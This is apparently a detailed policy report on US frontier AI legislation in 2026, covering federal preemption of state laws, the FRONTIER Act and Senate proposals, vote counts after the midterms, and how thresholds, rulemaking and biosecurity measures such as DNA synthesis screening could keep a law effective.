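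Attempts to displace state law without offering much in return have failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Such an order can pressure states but cannot repeal their laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue.

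### One rulebook or fifty

Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing, and that a federal framework would help only if it preempted those rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, also warns of a "fifty-state patchwork" in a press release from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

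The patchwork of state laws on frontier models is still small. The laws in California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions, and a developer can satisfy all three by meeting the strictest version of each duty. Companies have more reason to worry about the next few years. Tam notes in *United States* that Connecticut has already passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in that month's elections, and they think states may move faster than Congress. If a developer had to apply 20 definitions of an incident, legal analysis would take time away from dealing with the incident itself.

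A national law would also give voters in Ohio a say over rules that California now sets for everyone in practice. But states can act while Congress is deadlocked, and their attorneys general can sue when federal officials choose not to. ARI (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask for a strong federal minimum that states could exceed. They warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

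### Four designs for preemption

Congress can write a federal law as a *floor*, which lets states demand more, or as a *ceiling*, which does not. If the law has no clause on whether it overrides state law, courts generally ask whether a company can obey both laws and whether the state law obstructs Congress's goals. A developer can meet both a 72-hour state deadline and a 15-day federal one by reporting within 72 hours, so a court would probably let both stand, though a clause expressly overriding state law could change that result.

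Of the four, the White House framework of 20 March 2026 is closest to a pure ceiling. According to *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026), the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws, create no new regulator, rely on existing agencies and "industry-led standards", and shield developers from liability. MacCleery, a consumer-safety advocate, strongly opposes the framework, and her claim that it would permanently displace all state AI law is a hostile reading.

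OpenAI's "reverse federalism" would give more in return, because Congress would build on the duties that state laws share. It would then preempt state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks". Khan warns that courts will spend years defining this phrase unless Congress defines it precisely. A state law on AI-assisted fraud, for instance, might count as consumer protection or as frontier safety, depending on how the fraud worked.

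In June, Anthropic told Congress not to preempt state rules without passing a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risk, American Bazaar (2026) reports. Federal law would first have to match the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, which include outside evaluation and a way to block or deter dangerous releases.

ARI would compare federal and state duties individually. A company that complied with federal law would also satisfy any equivalent or weaker state duty, but a stricter state duty would still apply.

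Suppose a state requires incident reports within 72 hours and federal law allows 15 days. New York and Illinois chose 72 hours, and a draft bill that two House members published in June 2026 allowed 15 days. If a developer has good reason on 1 March to believe that a serious incident has happened, its first report would be due on these dates:

| Design | The state's 72-hour rule | First report due |
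|---|---|---|
| White House | Displaced | 16 March |
| OpenAI | Displaced | 16 March |
| Anthropic, if the federal law is too weak | Stays | 4 March |
| Anthropic, if the federal law is strong enough | Displaced | 16 March |
| ARI | Stays | 4 March |

The example gives the same date under the White House framework and OpenAI's plan only because it assumes a federal reporting rule. OpenAI's plan would guarantee such a rule, but the White House framework, as MacCleery describes it, would not. A Congress that took reverse federalism seriously would have good reason to choose a 72-hour deadline, since two of the three states did.

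A federal law could meet Anthropic's condition and still give companies 12 more days to report than New York's 72-hour rule does, because Anthropic's own plan allows 15 days. This is a weakness of judging a federal law as a whole, since a strong testing regime can make up for a slow reporting rule.

ARI's design keeps the faster deadline and still removes some duplication. If the federal deadline were 72 hours and the state's were 15 days, one federal report would satisfy both laws. The stricter duty is harder to identify when each law is stricter in one respect. A federal law might require companies to report any theft of model weights within 15 days, while a state might require a report within 72 hours but only if someone was hurt. A regulator could apply the state's deadline to thefts that caused injury and the federal deadline to the rest. That would preserve the stricter part of each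 law, but the company would again have to follow two sets of rules.

Congress could avoid much of this by copying the strictest existing state version of each duty and then preempting state laws. Nobody would lose any protection when the federal law took effect, but states could no longer respond to new dangers, so the bargain would be fair only if a federal regulator could raise the standards later.

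### The danger of a gap

Preemption can take effect the day a president signs a law, but the federal system that replaces state law may take years to build. If Congress preempted first, neither would be in operation in the meantime. Khan considers this the main risk in OpenAI's plan, which depends on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would preempt state frontier laws, could leave a gap in enforcement. It would give a new official 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing outside verifiers. If a president signed it on 1 March 2027 and preemption began immediately, both would be due on 28 August. Until then, California could no longer enforce its own law, and a developer could reasonably argue that it cannot write a framework to meet unpublished federal requirements. Agencies often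 miss such deadlines, so the gap could easily last longer.

Congress could impose some duties without a waiting period. Khan points out that SB 53 already has working definitions and penalties, which Congress could copy into federal law. Ways to measure loss of control and recursive self-improvement will take much longer to develop.

Congress could therefore keep each state duty in force until an official certified that its federal replacement was working. This would also give companies a reason to want the replacement finished quickly, whereas they would benefit from every month of federal delay if state law ended immediately. States would need a right to challenge the certificate in court, because an official sympathetic to the industry might sign it too early.

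A gap could also open later if Congress cut the regulator's budget or the regulator's head stopped enforcing the rules. The FRONTIER Act would partly guard against this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and seek penalties under the federal law, though states would lose the power to write these rules themselves.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

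The bill that has come closest to a full bargain began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published on 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes them as writing that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

Section 121 of the draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office acknowledged that the clause would displace a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data and parts of another on watermarking. Neither law is mainly about catastrophe. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would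 have had to publish safety frameworks and let in licensed auditors every six months, with CAISI in charge.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

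Obernolte and Trahan never introduced it as one bill, which might have had to pass through eight committees. They turned most of it into 11 smaller bills. These cleared the House Science Committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The frontier safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July and sent mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

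The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the draft's. According to the official summary from Rep. Trahan's office, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. California's training-data law would probably survive. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets, but all three have already been enacted, so a state could argue that the obligations they impose are not "new". Congress could settle this by listing in the bill the statutes it means to displace.

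The bill would also create a regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the verifiers. Its duties depend on a company's size:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit.
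- The very largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess them continuously.

The middle tier would cover some heavily funded young companies that state laws regulate lightly. Developer B, the invented start-up with $200 million in revenue and $400 million a year in research spending, would enter this tier after three years of spending at that rate. The bill is also stricter than state law on stolen weights, because it would require thefts to be reported even if nobody was hurt.

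Its test of adequacy would have verifiers ask whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is weaker than it looks, because a company could justify considerable danger by forecasting enormous benefits, and the people who benefited might not be the ones who bore the risk. A fixed limit on risk would be harder to argue around, though nobody can yet measure some of these risks well enough to set one.

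By December Trahan was rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her new version would preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. These changes bring the bill close to ARI's position on preemption. Obernolte had not agreed to them, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

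### Proposals in the Senate and beyond

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was circulating a draft of nearly 300 pages when the White House published its framework in March. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk.

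Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October. Under it, NIST would write measurable safety standards for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and automated improvement, with separate standards for open-source models. Companies could not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met the standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). This is a stricter condition for release than any of the four blueprints proposes. It would also give auditors great power, so Cantwell's eventual bill would have to specify who chooses them and how a developer can appeal.

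*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) names no sponsor, so it is unclear who would introduce it as a bill. It has three parts:

1. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a hazard scale within six months, with required safeguards for each level.
2. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their facilities and models.
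3. Companies that sell AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could face civil liability and penalties if they knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings.

The scale would resemble the biosafety levels for laboratories. Researchers can study a harmless strain of bacteria on an open bench, but need a sealed laboratory and protective suits for Ebola. For AI, a low level might require ordinary security and a high one might require isolated computers. Linking safeguards to danger makes more sense than linking them to a company's revenue. But a model's level could change when someone gives it better tools, which is less of a problem with a stored virus. Six months is very little time to define levels for loss of control.

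| Proposal | Hazard scale | Who examines developers | New regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | No | Licensed private auditors | No, CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act | No, tiers based on company size | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Yes, an Under Secretary |
| Cantwell's framework | No, risk-based standards | Government and independent experts | No, NIST writes the standards |
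| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Yes | Federal examiners inside companies | Unstated |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and have proposed permanently outlawing "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Democrats may therefore disagree about how much a federal law should do, as well as about whether it should replace state laws. On 30 November Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that rejects a ban but would slow the use of new models to build their successors, possibly with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

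### The votes after November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported the Senate result that night. By 1 December, Lau and colleagues had counted at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans in the House, and 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the Senate.

A bill needs a simple majority in the House. In the Senate, opponents can usually block a vote by *filibuster*, keeping debate open until 60 senators agree to end it. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

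| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These figures apply if every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill, but preemption makes unanimous Democratic support unlikely. If ten Democratic senators opposed the bill because it displaced state law, supporters would need 14 Republicans instead of 4 to end a filibuster. Dropping preemption might win back those ten, but it would probably lose Republicans who want a national standard.

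Four Republican votes look attainable, although senators can more easily express general support for acting on AI than vote for a particular bill. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists Blackburn, Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among the Republican senators who have led efforts to act on AI. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, hopes for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk".

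Trump is the larger obstacle. After the election he said, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," though he added that he was open to good ideas, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). In his own framework, he asks for preemption and opposes a new regulator. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would preempt state laws but also create a new regulator. Trahan's new version is more acceptable to Democrats, but it would weaken the preemption and so give Trump less reason to sign the bill.

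Overriding a presidential veto would be hard. Senators voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to leave state laws alone, so they can agree on AI, but agreeing on what companies must do is much harder. Wiblin, who wants far stricter rules, doubts that Congress could reach two-thirds without weakening a bill until it was of little use. He thinks narrower measures might win enough votes, such as protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and securing model weights against theft.

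### Defence and spending bills

Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill that the president badly wants. He must accept or reject a bill as a whole, so he might sign a defence bill despite disliking one of its chapters. But in December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto within ten days. The episode suggests that he is willing to veto such a bill over technology policy, and that members of his own party will vote against him to save it.

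In late 2026, chip export provisions had the best prospects of any AI provisions in the defence bill. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding restrictions, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also says the outgoing Congress may act on chips, but describes the scope and timing of other AI laws as uncertain under divided government.

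Annual spending bills are a good way to give CAISI more money, because a president who vetoes one could close parts of the government. They are less suited to creating permanent duties, because their conditions usually last only a year. Some budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the rules for those bills exclude most provisions that do not affect spending or revenue, and the bills can still be vetoed.

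From January, Democrats will have some powers that don't require the president's signature. Their committee chairs can demand documents and summon company executives to testify under oath, and the Senate can reject nominees for posts that deal with AI. Hearings could establish, for example, what happened in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, but they cannot force a developer to test its next model.

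### Where the bills stood in December

Obernolte had hoped for a November committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a package that included it. On 1 December, Trahan still had the bill for revision. No federal proposal for mandatory frontier safety rules had become law.

Democrats had also not settled who would write the next version. Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wanted a select committee on AI, which could spare a broad bill some of the delays that split up the Great American AI Act. Cruz opposed taking AI away from existing committees, and some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a similar committee in the House. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, had not taken a position.

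Any bill that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse when the new one meets on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

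## How can a law last while the technology changes?

If Congress passed a frontier AI law in 2027 with the nine-year term that ARI proposes, the law would have to outlast the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032. Developers would also keep finding cheaper ways to train models, so a threshold that covered every dangerous model in 2027 could miss many dangerous models by 2030. Making the law hard to change would help protect it from hostile politicians, but would also make it harder to update as the technology changes. Most of the tools in the blueprints help with one of these problems but make the other somewhat worse.

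### How orders and pledges end

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, along with 77 other orders and memoranda. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the AI order in one line and gives no reason specific to AI. Trump also told two senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. CAISI survived the revocation, but its name and mandate changed.

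A company does not need to win an election to withdraw a pledge. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer implies this. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

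The pledge had always been weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund point this out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. They add that Anthropic kept all its existing protections and began publishing regular risk reports. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

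Nine months later Anthropic paused anyway, although it had dropped its promise to do so. On 30 November it stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's measures as voluntary steps towards principles he wants in legislation. No outsider could have required the pause, and none can prevent the company from ending it early.

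### What a statute adds, and what Congress can still take away

The Senate filibuster and the presidential veto would make a frontier AI law hard to repeal, though they also make it hard to pass. A statute can also give companies and states the right to sue officials who ignore it, while Trump's June 2026 order expressly creates no such right.

But an agency can stop working while the law that created it remains in force. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. The office closed after Congress stopped funding it in 1995, although Congress never repealed its founding act. A president's appointees can also halt much of an agency's work without Congress. In February 2025 the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, told its staff to stop most of their work.

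CAISI would be easy to weaken in this way because it is small and has no permanent director. Congress could fund it several years in advance, or charge developers a fee, as New York and Illinois do, but neither step would force a reluctant administration to hire testers. The duties that need little help from the agency are therefore the most durable part of a frontier law. If CAISI stopped working, a developer would still have to publish its safety framework, and a state attorney general could enforce that duty if Congress had allowed it.

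### Leaving the details to an agency

Congress usually keeps a law up to date by putting the main duty in the statute and letting an agency write the details. ARI proposes this approach for reports on automated research. The statute would name the broad categories of research that developers must report on, and the regulator would set the subcategories, measurement rules and filing deadlines. If developers found a new way to automate experiments, the regulator could change what they had to count without asking Congress to amend the law.

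The agency could not do this quickly. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires it to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, answer the important ones and explain its final decision. The White House also reviews the most significant rules. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, studied 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average. An agency can skip the comments if it has "good cause", but courts interpret this exception narrowly.

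Khan points out that OpenAI's call for "adaptive institutions" leaves this process out, even though most of its proposals would bind companies. She thinks the process causes delay, but that open consultation also makes it harder for companies to influence a rule quietly and lets them plan ahead. The process also helps a rule survive a change of president. In 1983, the Supreme Court held that the Reagan administration had not given adequate reasons for dropping a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts. Biden's AI order lacked this protection.

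Agencies also have less freedom to interpret statutes than they once did. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. Suppose Congress required tests for "severe risk" without defining it, and CAISI decided that the term included political manipulation. A developer could now win in court by persuading the judge that another reading was better, even if CAISI's was reasonable.

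The Court still lets Congress expressly tell an agency to define a term or fill in the details of a statute, and judges then check mainly that the agency has stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. A clause telling the Commerce Secretary to define "frontier model" by rule, taking account of computation, cost and capability, would be much safer than leaving the term undefined. But Congress would have to work out in advance which terms are likely to need changing.

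Even an old rule may not be safe from lawsuits. Days after *Loper Bright*, the Court decided in *Corner Post* that the usual six-year limit for challenging a rule starts when the rule first harms the company that sues. A start-up founded in 2032 could therefore challenge a rule from 2027.

### The cyber-incident rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act is an example of a law whose duties had to wait for an agency's rule. Congress passed it in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Operators of essential services would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide exactly who must report and which incidents count.

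CISA published a proposal in April 2024. It then missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA also missed a September 2026 target, and that the rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still under review there on 11 November. Many commenters wanted clearer definitions, less paperwork and better alignment with other reporting rules. The act's reporting duties were still not in force more than four and a half years after it passed.

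A frontier AI rule should be easier to write in one respect, because the AI blueprints cover a handful of developers, while CISA's proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations. But those developers have a great deal at stake and the resources to argue over every definition. "Loss of control" is also harder to define than a hacked computer.

Congress could avoid the delay by writing a rule that applies unless the agency replaces it. It did this for hazardous waste in 1984, with what lawyers call a *hammer clause*. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not issued treatment standards by set dates, companies would lose the right to put untreated waste in landfills. Industry thus had reason to want the standards on time, and the EPA finished the last scheduled group in May 1990, just as the deadline arrived. An AI law could make every theft of model weights reportable within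 72 hours until the regulator wrote a more precise rule.

### Do planned reviews work?

Anthropic wants an agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covers, with input from industry, academics and civil society. ARI also proposes reviewing its computation threshold at fixed intervals, but does not say how long they should be.

The research on such reviews is only moderately encouraging. *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) looked for US health, safety and environmental programmes that both gathered new evidence and revised their rules in response, and found few. The best-known example is the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to review its air-quality limits every five years. For fine particles, the EPA set an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, then lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. The reviews brought new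 medical evidence into the law, but they often ran late, and campaigners had to sue to get some finished. Slow reviews matter less for air pollution than for AI, because the effect of pollution on the lungs does not change from year to year.

Export controls on computers are a closer parallel. In the late 1990s the United States restricted the sale of computers to countries such as China and Russia if the machines could perform more than 2 billion theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and by 2002 the government had raised the threshold to 190 billion. For part of that time the president had to give Congress 180 days' notice of an increase. The government's reviews of the threshold roughly kept up with the technology, but they were politically easy because each increase freed companies from the rules. An AI regulator would often have to lower its threshold,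 which would bring new companies under the law and give them a reason to object.

### How fast a threshold ages

If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years.

| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
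| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |

At the threefold rate, a company could in two years use about a ninth of the computation to match a model that only just reaches ARI's threshold today. The new model would be well below the threshold in ARI's plan and the state laws, but still slightly above Anthropic's. At the sixfold rate, it would be below all of them. Anthropic's lower threshold therefore gives lawmakers extra time before models this capable can fall below it, about 25 months at the threefold rate and 15 at the sixfold rate.

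Nobody knows the true rate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency improved about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. A sixfold rate is higher than all of these figures, but it could be realistic if progress has sped up since 2023.

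*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured improvement appears only in large training runs, so developers with few chips may gain much less. Both studies measure how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to whether it can help make a weapon. A small developer can also take a shortcut by training its model on a larger model's outputs.

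These uncertainties are a good reason not to fix one rate in law, but any plausible rate is fast compared with federal rulemaking. If rulemaking took a year, a new threshold would be three to six times too high when it took effect. If it took four years, the average that the Government Accountability Office found, the threshold would be 81 times too high at the threefold rate. Congress could instead make the threshold fall automatically each year unless the agency decided otherwise. But if efficiency improved more slowly than expected, the law would gradually cover harmless models.

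A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as chips get cheaper and ordinary companies train larger models. It could eventually cover many systems that are no longer remarkable and still miss an efficient one that is dangerous.

### Spending and capability as alternatives

Thresholds based on money also become outdated. Anthropic would adjust its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation, but the price of a given capability is falling. At the threefold rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. ARI's spending test counts all of a developer's training over a year, so a large company would probably still meet it. But ARI also requires a developer to meet the computation test, so it would not cover a company that spent $1 billion on many efficient models, each below 10²⁶ FLOP.

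A threshold based on capability would last longer because it measures the danger itself. For example, a law could cover any model that can take over a defended network without help, regardless of how much it cost to train. But developers can calculate a model's training computation before training begins, while they can measure its capability only by testing it once it exists. Tests also become too easy, as UK AISI's longest cyber tasks did once Mythos Preview could complete them all.

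The two kinds of threshold work better together. A low computation or spending threshold could determine which developers have to test their models, and the test results could determine which models need strict safeguards. Anthropic and ARI expect to move towards a capability threshold eventually. Until the tests are reliable, a low computation threshold is the safer choice, provided the first duty it triggers costs developers little.

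### Standards that can only rise

ARI would never let safety margins fall below the level already set, but it would let technical requirements change if the science improved. For example, suppose a standard required human testers to spend 500 hours trying to get around a model's safeguards. If an automated test later found more weaknesses in 50 hours, the regulator could require that test instead, because the public would be at least as safe.

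A rule of this kind, called a *ratchet*, has survived a change of president. In January 2001 the Clinton administration raised the minimum efficiency of new central air conditioners by 30%. The Bush administration tried to reduce the increase to 20%, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the law did not allow the Energy Department to weaken a standard it had already issued.

The court could compare the two air-conditioner standards because engineers have a unit for efficiency. Protection against loss of control has no such unit, so a judge might struggle to decide whether a new AI standard was weaker than the old one. A ratchet would also make mistakes harder to correct. If the regulator required a costly safeguard that turned out to be useless, it could remove the safeguard only after showing that doing so would not reduce safety. Officials who know they can't easily loosen a standard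 may set the first ones too low. ARI's ratchet is therefore best suited to subjects that people can already measure, such as the security of model weights.

### Laws that expire

An expiry date, or *sunset*, forces Congress to reconsider a law that may no longer fit, and it may win votes from members who would not support a permanent law. Particular functions would come up for review before ARI's nine-year limit ran out, and the Government Accountability Office would examine each one.

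A sunset clause also lets opponents end a law by doing nothing. Until July 2023, CISA inspected security at about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites under a programme that Congress had to renew periodically. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the programme lapsed. Sunsets can work better when powerful officials want to keep a law. The intelligence agencies pressed Congress to renew Section 702, a surveillance power created in 2008, and Congress did so in 2012, 2018 and 2024, adding new limits the last two times.

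A frontier AI regulator might have few allies that strong. Congress could make the basic duties permanent, such as reporting incidents and publishing frameworks, and set expiry dates only for the most intrusive powers, such as emergency orders to stop a release. An unpopular power could then lapse while the rest of the law stayed in force.

### Duties that wait for capacity

OpenAI would delay compulsory tests until CAISI is ready, and Khan gives a reason to wait. CAISI would be building several new functions at once, which she calls a common way for new agencies to underdeliver. If the tests became compulsory too early, CAISI might miss most of its deadlines.

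OpenAI does not say who would decide when CAISI was ready. A president who disliked compulsory testing could keep the centre short of staff and then cite the shortage as a reason to wait. ARI's proposal avoids part of this problem because its private verifiers would have to wait for an official's certificate but its government examiners would not. Congress could also set a date by which CAISI must start testing at least the two or three most capable models, with others added as the centre grew. A firm date would put more pressure on Congress to provide the money.

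### Who influences an adaptive regulator?

A regulator that can update its rules can also weaken them. Khan argues that such a body is continuously open to influence by "the most technically capable party before it", which in this field is usually a developer. She is especially concerned about measurement. OpenAI proposes that CAISI write the tests for recursive self-improvement in collaboration with the companies, using figures they supply. If those tests decided when stricter duties began, companies could influence the law's effect without any change to the statute, and Khan thinks this influence could outlast the statute itself.

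Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025) go further than OpenAI in sharing the work. For *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, they interviewed 49 technology executives, policymakers and congressional staff. They propose that government, industry and civil society revise standards together, with private auditors checking compliance. Their system would not itself need a new law. To limit the influence of the largest laboratories, they would rotate the leadership of the bodies that write the standards. Rotation would stop one company from dominating but would do little if the companies all wanted the same weak standard. A standard without a law behind it is also easy to abandon, as Anthropic's pledge was.

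Khan would still let industry contribute, since it has much of the expertise. She would have CAISI publish its methods, get independent experts to validate them, and keep the final say over those methods. ARI gives its regulator similar control. ARI's ratchet would add some protection, because developers could lobby against a stricter standard but could not easily get an existing one weakened.

Politicians can also put pressure on the regulator. The administration has reportedly already stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Congress could require the regulator to publish the evidence for every change to a threshold or standard, along with what companies and White House officials asked for. This would slow revisions, but a court could then see whether the regulator changed a rule because the technology had changed or because someone had asked it to.

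## What would a resilience strategy across government agencies contain?

Even a law that Congress kept up to date would miss some dangerous models. Testers can overlook a capability, and a US statute does little to constrain a developer in China or a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model. Resilience measures aim to limit the damage from an attack or accident, no matter who built the model.

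The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, so it expects Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos widely by the end of 2026. Some attackers won't need to wait that long, because even mid-tier systems can give hackers a meaningful advantage, according to Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy (Help Net Security, *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, 2026).

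Better defences could also reduce the need for restrictions. IFP argues that if American computer systems had been highly secure and quick to patch, the government would not have needed to restrict Anthropic's models in June. Nobody can check this, because the Commerce Department gave no details of its concern. But a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous when defenders can fix those flaws within days.

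### Preventing biological attacks

IFP says that experts hotly debate whether AI helps novices make biological weapons, and that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025. Models have kept improving on biology benchmarks since then. IFP worries mainly that attackers mostly lack information, which AI can supply, while defenders mostly lack factories, equipment and suitable buildings, which take years to provide. Most of the proposed defences would also help in a natural pandemic, so they are worth considering even if AI adds little to the danger.

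Anyone who wants to build a virus from scratch needs its genetic material, and usually orders it from a company that makes synthetic DNA. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. Anthropic proposes making this screening compulsory and extending it to makers of benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory print DNA without placing an order.

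Anthropic wants companies to look for "known or predicted" hazards, because checking against a list of known sequences is no longer enough. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had used AI to redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After the makers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

American companies can still skip screening, although many do it voluntarily. The Biden administration published a framework in 2024 that applied to buyers with federal research money. In May 2025 Trump told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace it within 90 days. More than a year after that deadline, IFP is still asking the office for the new version. It also wants Congress to require screening, as the proposed American Biotechnology Competitiveness Act would. Screening is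 cheap compared with the other biological measures, and a law would keep companies that screen from losing customers to those that don't.

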